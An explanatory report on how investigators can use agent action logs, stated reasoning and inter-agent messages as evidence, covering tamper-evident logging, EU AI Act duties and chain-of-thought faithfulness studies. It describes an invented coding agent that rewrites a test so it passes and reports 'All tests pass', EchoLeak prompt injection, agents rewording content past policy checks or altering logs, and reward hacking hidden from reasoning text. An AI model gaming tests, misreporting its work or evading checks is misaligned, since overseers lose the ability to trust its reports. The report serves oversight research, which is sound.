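# Action logs, stated reasoning and agent messages as evidence of what an AI system did

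## The three kinds of record an AI agent leaves

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools such as a command line or a web browser, receive the results and act again. Companies use agents to write code, do research and handle office work. When an agent does something unexpected, investigators usually have three kinds of record: logs of its actions, the reasons it stated, and the messages it exchanged with other agents.

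An agent's final output alone rarely explains much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Someone then has to work out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues think most agent systems now in use cannot support a confident answer.

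EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, raised a similar difficulty in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal private data without any action by the user. Microsoft dealt with the flaw after researchers reported it. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the public advisories describe what happened and omit the material that would show how and why Copilot complied. To learn more, an investigator would need logs of the incoming email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text the model generated along the way.

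### How an agent run works

A language model only generates text, so a separate program, the harness, opens files and sends network requests for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to take an action such as running a command, reading a file or querying a service. The harness executes any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the user and no further call.

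In Bolin's worked example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. After the model's first reply, a few items are added to the prompt. The first is a reasoning item, which holds a short summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt. The next is the tool call, a command that prints the README file. The command's output follows, with the same identifier as the call so that software can match the two. The turn ends with a message to the user: "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture."

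Within a step, the model writes some reasoning and a request, and the harness runs the request and records the result. At the end, the model writes its own account of the work. Anyone who opens the file later sees all of this as a single column of text, so it takes care to track where each line came from.

### Action logs, stated reasoning and agent messages

An action log is a record of tool calls, results and state changes, written by software rather than the model. Developers usually get one by adding logging code to the harness. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, names wrappers, decorators and tracing hooks as the usual mechanisms. A wrapper is code around a function that can record the function's name, arguments, call time and result whenever the harness calls it. Other logging tools run outside the harness, at a gateway that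 the agent's requests must pass through.

Developers choose which actions to log. Nian and colleagues want entries for tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers of work to another agent. They also want each entry to have enough detail to reconstruct the action, because a line showing that an agent called a database is of little use to an auditor without the query or the returned data.

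The model writes the tool call, so the command in a log entry is the model's text. The harness records when it received the request, that it ran it, and what result it got. The system that receives the request may also keep its own record, such as a web server's access log. This is an effect record, and it comes from outside the harness.

Stated reasoning is any text in which the model gives reasons. It includes the chain of thought, which the model generates before an answer or an action. Logging tools can extract the chain of thought when the model's provider makes it available. *AgentTrace* (2026), a logging framework, extracts thinking segments and fields with names like "plan" or "reflection" and records them on what it calls a cognitive surface. It records calls to databases, file systems and web services on a separate contextual surface. An agent's user may be able to read only a summary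 of the reasoning, as in Codex.

Other stated reasoning comes after the act, often in a closing message, and an agent will normally also explain an action whenever a user asks. The model generates these after-the-fact explanations from the text in its prompt at that moment, which may not include the full history. Bolin writes that Codex, for example, replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length.

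An agent message is the channel's stored copy of text or a file that one agent sends to another. The channel might be a shared folder, a message board or the harness itself. In Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, one agent can pass work to a collaborator much as it would call a tool. AWS's *Track agent's step-by-step reasoning process using trace* describes each field in the record of such a handover. The record includes the collaborator's name, the text sent to it, the text it returned and the agents that forwarded the user's request along the way.

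Researchers who study agent records draw similar distinctions in different terms. Wang and colleagues treat communication and reasoning as separate criteria for logging tools. A tool that captures only an agent's local tool calls does not meet the communication criterion, and one that records prompts, responses and visible actions does not meet the reasoning criterion unless it also records explicit plans or rationales. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, list built-in traces and rationales under one heading and logs, provenance and replay under another, and add that systems with several agents require examining the communication between them.

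### Events and claims

These records differ in whether software or the model wrote them, and in whether they record an event or make a claim about one.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end its run with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Booking software stores the reservation, while the statement is a claim written by the model, which can generate it whether or not anything happened in the database.

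Usually, software records events and models make claims, but an agent message involves both. Suppose one agent writes to another, "The backup is complete." The channel's software records that the first agent sent these words to the second at a certain time. The statement that the backup is complete is the model's claim, and storing it on a server doesn't make it any truer.

Both the arrival of a message and the truth of its contents can matter to an investigation. If an agent deleted the original files after receiving a message that they had been backed up, the message may help explain the deletion even if no backup ever existed.

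Similarly, a stored chain of thought records that the model generated those words before the tool call, but it doesn't establish that the words reflect what produced the call. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and Ezell and colleagues caution that a chain of thought does not always have it.

Action logs can also contain claims. Codex, for example, has a planning tool that takes a plan and an optional explanation as arguments. A call to this tool looks like any other in the log. It records that the model updated its plan, but the explanation is stated reasoning, and an investigator should read it that way.

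### Transcripts and "decision traces"

Investigators rarely get the three kinds of record in separate files. A transcript covers one agent run and, by Anthropic's definition, includes the outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. A Bedrock trace also covers one run and can contain a rationale, the input to a tool, the result and an exchange with a collaborating agent. The "activity log" that Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep covers every input and output of the system, including the model's reasoning. A file called a "log" may therefore contain text the model wrote as well as entries generated by software.

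Field names can mislead in the same way. AWS's reference page *Rationale* describes the field of that name as the reasoning the agent "uses to justify carrying out an action group" (a set of operations open to the agent). The field holds a string of text. Calling that text the reasoning behind the action assumes something that is often in dispute.

The term "decision trace" needs the most care because software vendors often use it for a bundle that includes the model's own rationale. In *What are decision traces in a context graph?*, a page by the database company Neo4j, Stegeman lists the decision, its outcome, the reasoning steps, the tool calls and the surrounding context as parts of a decision trace. Stegeman says a decision trace explains why the agent made the decision, while an application log records what happened and when. Another Neo4j page makes the same contrast with a traditional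 audit log, which "just records actions".

Stegeman's sample program shows how a trace comes to include the "why". For a refund request, it stores a thought, "Check refund eligibility against policy", and a call to a policy-lookup tool, with the order number and the result (eligible, within a 30-day window). In a working system, the result would come from the tool and the thought, presumably, from the model, but the database stores both as parts of one trace. The trace contains only what the developer's code records.

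This report uses "decision trace" more narrowly, to mean the time-ordered account of inputs, actions and results that an investigator can assemble from action logs. It excludes the model's own account of why it acted. The vendors' bundle, which includes that account, may well be more convenient for a company that wants to look up how it treated earlier refunds. It is awkward for an investigation because the model's stated reason is recorded as the explanation before anyone has checked whether it had anything to do with what produced the action.

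### An invented example: the edited test

In an invented example, a program that adds sales tax to prices fails an automated test. The test expects 107 for an item that costs 100 at a tax rate of 7 per cent, but the program returns 100. A developer instructs a coding agent to fix the program. The agent runs the tests, sees the failure, opens the test file and changes the expected value from 107 to 100. It runs the tests again and they pass, although the program still returns 100. It then sends the message "All tests pass." to a second agent, whose job is to publish finished programs.

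The next day the developer notices the change and asks the coding agent about it. By then the run has left these records:

| Record | Who wrote it | Event it records | Claim in its content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log | Software | The agent ran the tests, rewrote the test file and ran the tests again | None about reasons |
| Version history of the project | Software | The test file changed and the program file did not | None about reasons |
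| Chain of thought before the edit | Model | The model generated this text before the edit | "The expected value looks out of date, so I will correct it." |
| Message to the second agent | Model wrote the words; the channel added sender, recipient and time | These words went to the second agent | "All tests pass." |
| Reply to the developer | Model | The model generated this answer to the developer's question | "I corrected an outdated test." |

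An investigator can ask what the agent did, what it communicated, and why it acted as it did. People tend not to separate these questions, and a question like "Did the agent cheat?" combines all three.

An account of what the agent did covers the commands it ran and which files it changed, when, and through which tool call. Many rules apply to these actions. Nian and colleagues use the term "structural policy" for a rule that a machine can check against the record, such as a requirement that a user approve a certain tool before the agent calls it. "Do not edit the tests" could be a rule of this kind. A checker could establish a breach without seeing the agent's reasons, provided the log has the fields the rule refers to.

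The agent's three-word message to the second agent is true, since the tests do pass, but it omits that they pass because the agent rewrote one of them. Such a message would normally mean that the program works, and the second agent may have had nothing else to go on. To establish who knew what, an investigator has to read the message as it arrived and whatever else the second agent could read, such as the version history.

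The model may have made the edit because of signs that the test was out of date, as it wrote in its chain of thought. Or it may have made the edit simply because that was the shortest way to a passing run, in which case it would have done the same for any failing test and written a suitable justification first. The harness log would contain the same entry in either case, so it can't show why the model made the edit.

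## Action logs: what they prove and how they fail

Several programs handle a tool call on its way from the model to the outside world and back, and normally just one of them writes the log entry. What the entry proves about what the agent did, and when, depends on which program wrote it.

### The path of a tool call

Take an invented online shop that uses an agent to answer complaints. The model requests a refund of £40 for a customer, and the request passes through five points:

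1. The model generates a structured request with the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount.
2. The harness parses this text. It checks that the text is a valid call to a tool the agent may use, and extracts the arguments.
3. An executor runs the call. Here the executor is a small program that has the shop's password for a payment service and sends the service a network request.
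4. The payment service moves the money.
5. The service's reply comes back through the executor to the harness, which adds it to the model's prompt.

A developer can log the call at any of these points.

| Source of the entry | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stored model output | The model generated this request | Whether any software acted on it |
| Harness, after parsing | The harness accepted or refused a call with these arguments | Whether the call ran |
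| Executor | The program sent the request, and it ended with this status | Whether anything changed at the other end |
| Payment service | The money moved | Which agent, or which person, was behind the request |
| Harness, on return | This reply went into the model's prompt | Whether the reply was accurate |

A model can request a refund without the software executing the request, and the software can execute it without the refund taking effect. If the shop caps refunds at £30 and the model requests more, the harness blocks the call. The stored model output then contains a refund request although no refund exists. If the harness allows the call, the payment service may return "accepted" and then cancel the payment an hour later because the customer has closed the account. The executor's log then records a success although the customer never received the refund.

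A log can also record a failure when the action succeeded. Suppose the payment service moves the money but its reply gets lost. The executor waits thirty seconds and logs a timeout. The model sees the timeout error in its prompt and requests the refund again, and the second request succeeds. The harness log now shows one failed refund and one successful one. The customer has received £80, and only the payment service's record shows both payments.

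The entry for the returned result is also evidence of what the model had to go on at the next step. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because the harness, the code around the model, didn't pass on all the error messages from the terminal. An investigator with only the terminal's full output might conclude that the agent had ignored the errors, but the text that the harness returned would show that some of them never reached the model.

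### How logs go wrong

An incomplete log can easily look complete. Nian and colleagues return to their example of an agent that discloses customer data by email, and suppose that its log contains a query of the customer records followed by a sent email. The log omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent changed the content and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor can't distinguish an ordinary email from one that the agent reworded to get past the check. Nian and colleagues find that current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handovers as identifiable phases of a run.

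A missing entry is also ambiguous. If the log contains no approval, perhaps nobody approved the email, or someone did and no software recorded it. Explicit markers for the start and end of each phase could settle this, but Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem.

Some gaps come from the form of the log. Ezell and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent whose log consists of screen snapshots. If the user or the agent agreed to a website's data collection policy in an earlier session, the snapshots may not show it.

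A log can also name the wrong agent or user. In another scenario from Nian and colleagues, agent A passes a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on that queries an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log correctly attributes the query to agent B but omits that A started the task and that B selected the add-on during the run. Similarly, if an agent uses an employee's password to delete a customer's file, the company's database will record the employee as the person who deleted it. And when one agent serves several people from a shared store of saved material, something saved for one user can end up in another user's task without any attack.

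Clock errors cause subtler trouble, because investigators often need to know which event came first. For example, a harness log might show that an agent read a "do not delete" notice at 14:05:00, while a database server's log shows that the agent's deletion arrived at 14:03:30. The agent appears to have deleted the data before it could have known about the notice. But if the harness's clock runs three minutes fast, the agent read the notice at 14:02:00 and deleted the data ninety seconds later. An investigator can correct for this by finding an event that appears in both logs, such as an earlier query, and comparing its two times. If neither log records times, each may still preserve the order of its own entries, but the order of events across the two logs is mostly guesswork.

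Some commands act long after the harness has logged them. An agent might run a command that starts a clean-up script in the background, which waits an hour and then deletes a folder. The command finishes in a fraction of a second, and the harness records that it succeeded. The run may have ended by the time the script deletes the folder. The harness log has no entry for the deletion and no tool call close to it in time. To connect the deletion to the command, an investigator needs the operating system's record of which process started which, and a copy of the script as it was when it ran. If the agent downloaded the script from a website, the version there now may be different.

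Finally, people or AI agents can alter a log after the event. An attacker may want to hide a break-in, or an administrator may want to hide a mistake. An agent with permission to write files may be able to rewrite the log of its own run, either deliberately or while tidying up. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which a later section covers, encountered altered tool-call records.

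### Records outside the agent's reach

The simplest protection is to keep the log somewhere the agent can't write. Harnesses often run on the same machine as the agent's commands, so a log file there is only as safe as the machine. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left it unusable. If the only log had been on that computer, it would have been hard to access afterwards, even if the agent had never touched it. Keeping the log at a gateway on a separate machine, with credentials the agent doesn't have, avoids this.

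An effect record held by another party is also useful because different software produced it. If a bug in the shop's harness logs every refund as £40, whatever the actual amount, a second log from the same harness will probably repeat the mistake, but the payment service's record won't. When two records agree, a shared error is much less likely to be the reason if unrelated systems wrote them than if one program wrote both.

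Outside records are weak on attribution, however. The payment service identifies the shop by its password, so its record may not show that an agent was involved, let alone which one. That record is the best evidence that the money moved, but rather poor evidence of what caused the payment. Developers can have the executor attach a unique identifier to each request, which the service stores with the payment. An investigator can then match the payment to a particular tool call without relying on timestamps. All of this assumes that the agent hasn't broken into the other party's systems, since it could then tamper with the effect record too.

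### Hash chains

Where a log has to stay on a machine that someone might take over, cryptography can at least expose later changes. The basic tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and with a good function it is practically impossible to find another text that gives it too. In a hash chain, the code for each entry covers the previous entry's code together with the new entry:

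code of entry *n* = hash(code of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

Here is a chain for the coding agent that edited a test, with made-up codes of four characters. (SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives 64.)

| Entry | Text | Input to the hash function | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the tests: one failed | 0000 and the text of entry 1 | 4f1a |
| 2 | Changed the expected value from 107 to 100 | 4f1a and the text of entry 2 | b83c |
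| 3 | Ran the tests: all passed | b83c and the text of entry 3 | 07d9 |

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to "Read the test file". Anyone who recalculates its code now gets, say, e562, which doesn't match the stored b83c. The forger can replace b83c with e562, but the code of entry 3 depends on b83c, so entry 3 then fails the check. If the forger recalculates that code too, the whole chain is consistent again, with a new last code of, say, 91f0. An investigator can then detect the forgery only with a copy of the original last code, 07d9, stored somewhere else. That copy would also reveal that someone had removed entry 3 from the end, since entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves.

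Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), made such forgery harder for machines that only occasionally contact a trusted one, such as an electronic wallet that sometimes connects to a bank's computer. In their scheme the two machines start with a shared secret key, *A*₀. For each entry *j*, the logging machine calculates three things:

- the chain value *Y*ⱼ = hash(*Y*ⱼ₋₁, encrypted text of entry *j*, type of entry *j*)
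- an authentication code *Z*ⱼ, which it calculates from *Y*ⱼ and the current key *A*ⱼ
- the next key *A*ⱼ₊₁ = hash(*A*ⱼ)

The logging machine then erases the old key. An intruder who takes over that machine finds only the latest key and can't calculate earlier keys or forge earlier entries, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can calculate every later key and check the whole log. The intruder can delete entries, but the trusted machine will notice the next time the two machines are in contact.

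Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after the takeover, the machine will write whatever the intruder wants, and no security measure can protect those entries. Cryptography can't prevent deletion either, so they suggest hardware that can't erase, such as a writable CD-ROM or a paper printout, and cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They also point out that the problem disappears if the logging machine has a fast and reliable connection to the trusted one, because it can send each entry as soon as it creates it. Most agents already need a network connection to reach their model, so sending entries immediately is often the better option for them.

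Even an unbroken hash chain doesn't show that an entry was true when it was written. If a faulty harness records "Read the test file" while the agent is changing that file, the hash is computed from the false text, and the chain will pass every later check. In a 2006 mailing-list discussion that Travis H. reproduces in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey said that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

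The company that stores a log may have something to hide. It could show one version to its customers and another to an auditor. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), design a log to detect this kind of deception. After every new event, the logging service must publish a signed code that commits it to the entire contents of the log so far. Auditors collect these codes from different places and require the service to prove that a particular event is in the log and that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one. With an ordinary hash chain, proving that one event is in a log of 80 million events could take 800 megabytes of data. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree, which reduces the proof to 3 kilobytes.

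They add that tampering will go undetected unless someone examines the log. Like Schneier and Kelsey, they can't guarantee that an entry is true. A malicious client "could insert garbage", and the log would preserve it unchanged. In an agent system, the client is usually the harness.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues think a log must meet five conditions, including integrity, before an auditor can give a defensible verdict on what an agent did. They derive these conditions from the parts of such a verdict: an action, its context, a finding that the action complied with or violated a policy, a responsible party, and a guarantee that the record is sound.

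| Condition | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record; amount of the run that is missing |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the agent complied? | Share of rules that the record can settle; delay between a violation and its discovery |
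| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can an auditor trust the record? | Level of protection; time and computing power needed to verify it |

Log protection runs from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At level 1, the log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 adds a hash chain. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it.

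Checking a log against a policy rule can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the rule, or leave the question undecided. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries has, the rule is undecidable however many entries there are. For example, if the shop requires a manager's approval for large refunds and the log has no field for approvals, more entries won't show whether the agent complied. So developers need to know which rules they will want to check before they decide what to log.

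To show that better logging is practical, Nian and colleagues use Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls after the harness parses them and before they run. It scans the arguments, applies the operator's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. In tests it blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, against 1 to 30 seconds for a typical model response. Aegis also writes a signed, hash-chained record of every call it intercepts, so it reaches level 3. Its weakness is attribution, because it records which agent made the call but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

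The evidence that today's systems fall short is less direct. Agent Audit, another tool from Nian and colleagues, scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent involved a tool accepting unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That seems plausible, but the scan didn't measure logging, and a project with poor security could still keep detailed logs.

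They also tested what an auditor can recover when no log survives. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern set by a secret key. An auditor with the right information can later use that pattern to work out which agent wrote which part of a joint text. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. In a harder test, in which the researchers removed all agent identities, the reported rate fell to 22 to 24 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for the alternative methods. The method recovers only authorship, so it can't establish whether an agent deleted a file or checked a policy.

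All three tools come from the same group of researchers, who acknowledge this and call for independent replication. They haven't yet fully audited any one system against all five conditions, and they don't say what score on each measure is high enough.

### What developers should keep

Investigators can't use a log that the developer has already deleted. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish what an incident report should contain from what developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep in case an investigator needs more. The report can omit or redact sensitive material, but the stored records should be complete.

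They want the stored logs to cover the model's inputs and outputs and every other component, such as filters and the code that parses the model's output. Each entry should include a time, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and an identifier for the model or component. An investigator could then find out, for instance, that the model's request was fine and that the parsing code garbled it.

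For tools, they ask for details that a harness log often lacks:

- what the agent did or attempted with the tool, and what information came back
- the instructions the agent had for using the tool
- how the agent got access, for example with a user's password, a developer's password or an account it created itself
- what the tool knew about the user and could use for personalisation
- the state of the tool before, during and after the interaction, such as the contents of a shopping cart
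- any errors and their causes

The record of the tool's state is particularly helpful because it shows what effect a call had once it was executed. If a shopping cart was empty before the agent's call and held three laptops afterwards, an investigator can see the change without trusting the tool's reply to the model.

Developers should also keep a log of changes to the model and the surrounding code, so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced the problem. In serious cases, investigators may need access to the version of the system that was running at the time to reconstruct the incident.

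Complete logs contain a lot of private information and cost money to store, so Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that developers can extend if an investigation becomes necessary. They also suggest longer storage where an incident would be more likely or more severe, such as when an agent makes purchases from a user's account. They cite as a model Anthropic's policy in 2025, which was to store data for 30 days by default and for up to two years if the company detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored no data, which may make a full investigation impossible.

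### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some logging, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems that are part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that edits code for a software company would not normally qualify.

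Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and to monitoring its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention hash chains or any other protection against alteration.

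Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the automatically generated logs they control. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and requires them to monitor how the systems operate.

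None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. In July 2026 the European Union adopted a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of the three articles, but several of its other provisions affect them. A system already on the market before the relevant date will come under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Commission may limit duties such as those in Articles 12 and 19 for some systems in products where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. The EU's AI Office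 also gains the power, for systems it supervises directly, to order a company to keep any data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance.

### Why a perfect log leaves the motive open

A log that met all five conditions, with every action recorded, every clock correct and every entry true, would establish what the agent did and often who set it to work. It would not establish the motive, meaning whatever in the model and its prompt produced those tool calls and not others. Using the word "motive" this way doesn't assume that the model has a human-like mind.

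EchoLeak was a flaw that let a malicious email extract private data through Microsoft's Copilot. Ezell and colleagues suggest that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the email's hidden commands from the user's own requests, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The input and output are the same in both cases, but the remedies could well differ. The first calls for better separation of trusted and untrusted text, while the second suggests that separation alone would not be enough.

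Another example from Ezell and colleagues has the same ambiguity. A coding agent asked to add card payments to a website builds its own form for card details, although the payment company supplies a safer one. They class this as a decision-making error, meaning that the agent chose badly among its options. But an agent that had overlooked the company's form would write the same code, and that would be an observation error.

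More logging helps rule out motives. If a complete record of an agent's prompt contains no hidden instruction, the agent can't have been following one. But several possible motives can be present at once. For example, an agent might delete a folder of old backups while installing a program. The log might show that the disk was 97 per cent full, that a web page the agent had read contained hidden text telling it to delete backups, and that the folder held the only evidence of a file the agent had overwritten by mistake. The agent would have issued the same command whether it was making space, obeying the hidden text or covering up its mistake.

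These motives would lead to different actions only in different circumstances. An agent that was only making space would have left the folder alone if the disk had been half empty, and an agent that was only obeying the hidden text would have left the folder alone if the web page had not contained it. The log covers a single run, in which the disk was full and the hidden text was on the page.

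## Reasoning written before an action

The log can't show why the agent deleted the folder of backups, so an investigator would naturally look next at its chain of thought. If the agent wrote "The disk is 97 per cent full, so I'll clear the old backups" just before the command, that is a plausible reason, but the investigator still has to ask whether it had anything to do with the deletion. Researchers have tested this kind of text in experiments since 2023 and still disagree about how far to trust it.

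### How text can carry a calculation

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which does a calculation on the results of the layer below. It then adds the token to the text and starts again at the bottom layer.

Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, in which results only move up through the layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from a high layer can reach a low one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a model can take before writing anything, if each step depends on the last. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 layers could take at most 100 such steps before its first token. If it wrote 49 tokens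 of reasoning before a one-token answer, the answer could depend on a chain of up to 5,000 steps.

If a calculation is long enough, the model therefore has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 36 by writing 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then adding them to get 1,692. If someone changes 282 to 292 before the addition and the model then answers 1,702, it used the written figure to get its answer.

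Korbak and colleagues conclude that a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is difficult enough, and that people can understand this text by default. Only the first conclusion follows from the architecture. A model could give words private meanings, but training on human text gives it a strong tendency to use them as people do.

Training also makes revealing text more likely in reasoning models, which generate long chains of thought before they answer. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The score usually depends on the final answer, so a plan to cheat would lower the score if the model wrote it there, but not if the model wrote it in the chain of thought. For this reason, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the chain of thought to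 a private space.

### Calculation without text

A model can do short calculations within its layers without writing them down, so a simple influence on its answer may leave no trace in the text. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of reasoning in text from the propensity to do so. A model may write out a reason when it doesn't need to, but a change in training could remove that habit.

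*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2024 work by Dutta and colleagues, which found that models solved problems by an unwritten shortcut while also following the written procedure, and that the two paths converged in later layers. A model may therefore write a sound derivation for an answer it would have given without it. Circuit tracing, which follows the calculation through the model's layers, can sometimes distinguish the shortcut from the written procedure, but it takes a lot of work and covers only one example at a time.

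### Biased prompts and damaged reasoning

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes one of the best-known early experiments, from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with added features that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a suggestion attributed to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their chains of thought didn't mention it. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* disputes how much this shows, but accepts that it rules out a simple picture in which the question determines the chain of thought and the chain of thought alone determines the answer.

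Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning itself. They gave a model multiple-choice questions from eight sets and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. They cut each sample off at the end of each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four probably didn't produce it.

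The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school-level science questions.

In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30 per cent of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model's original reasoning reached the correct answer, 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in that reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

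The table gives results for five of the sets. A dependence score of 0 means the damage never changed the answer, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the text.

| Question set | Dependence: reasoning cut short | Dependence: mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
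| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

A model's answers can evidently depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning improved accuracy very little, but the answers depended on it more than they did on any other dataset except AQuA.

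Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether extra computation alone would help, and found no improvement. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which counts against the idea that its wording encoded hidden information useful to the model.

On most tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning, perhaps because they could do more of the work without it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a later re-examination, notes that the result came from a single family of proprietary models. Within that family, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored as more faithful than both smaller and larger models.

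*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a newer version of the test, which corrupts a step, deletes everything after it and examines the model's internal state as well as its answer. Deleting the later steps matters because a model that continues from a mistake may correct it, and the unchanged answer would then wrongly suggest that the model had ignored the text.

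If damaging the reasoning changes the answer, the model was using the text. But even a large effect doesn't prove that the model used only the text, or that it wrote down every relevant part of the calculation, as *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions.

### Planted hints

Researchers can learn more about omissions by planting an influence themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or grading code that accepts only A. If a model answers B without the hint and A with it, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers can look for an acknowledgement of it in the chain of thought.

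According to Young, when hints influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route the developer didn't intend. Training increased the models' use of the hints, but their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The test covered 498 questions, six types of hint and 41,832 runs. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

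How often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9 per cent for hints based on someone's stated opinion and 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency. In work that Young cites, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

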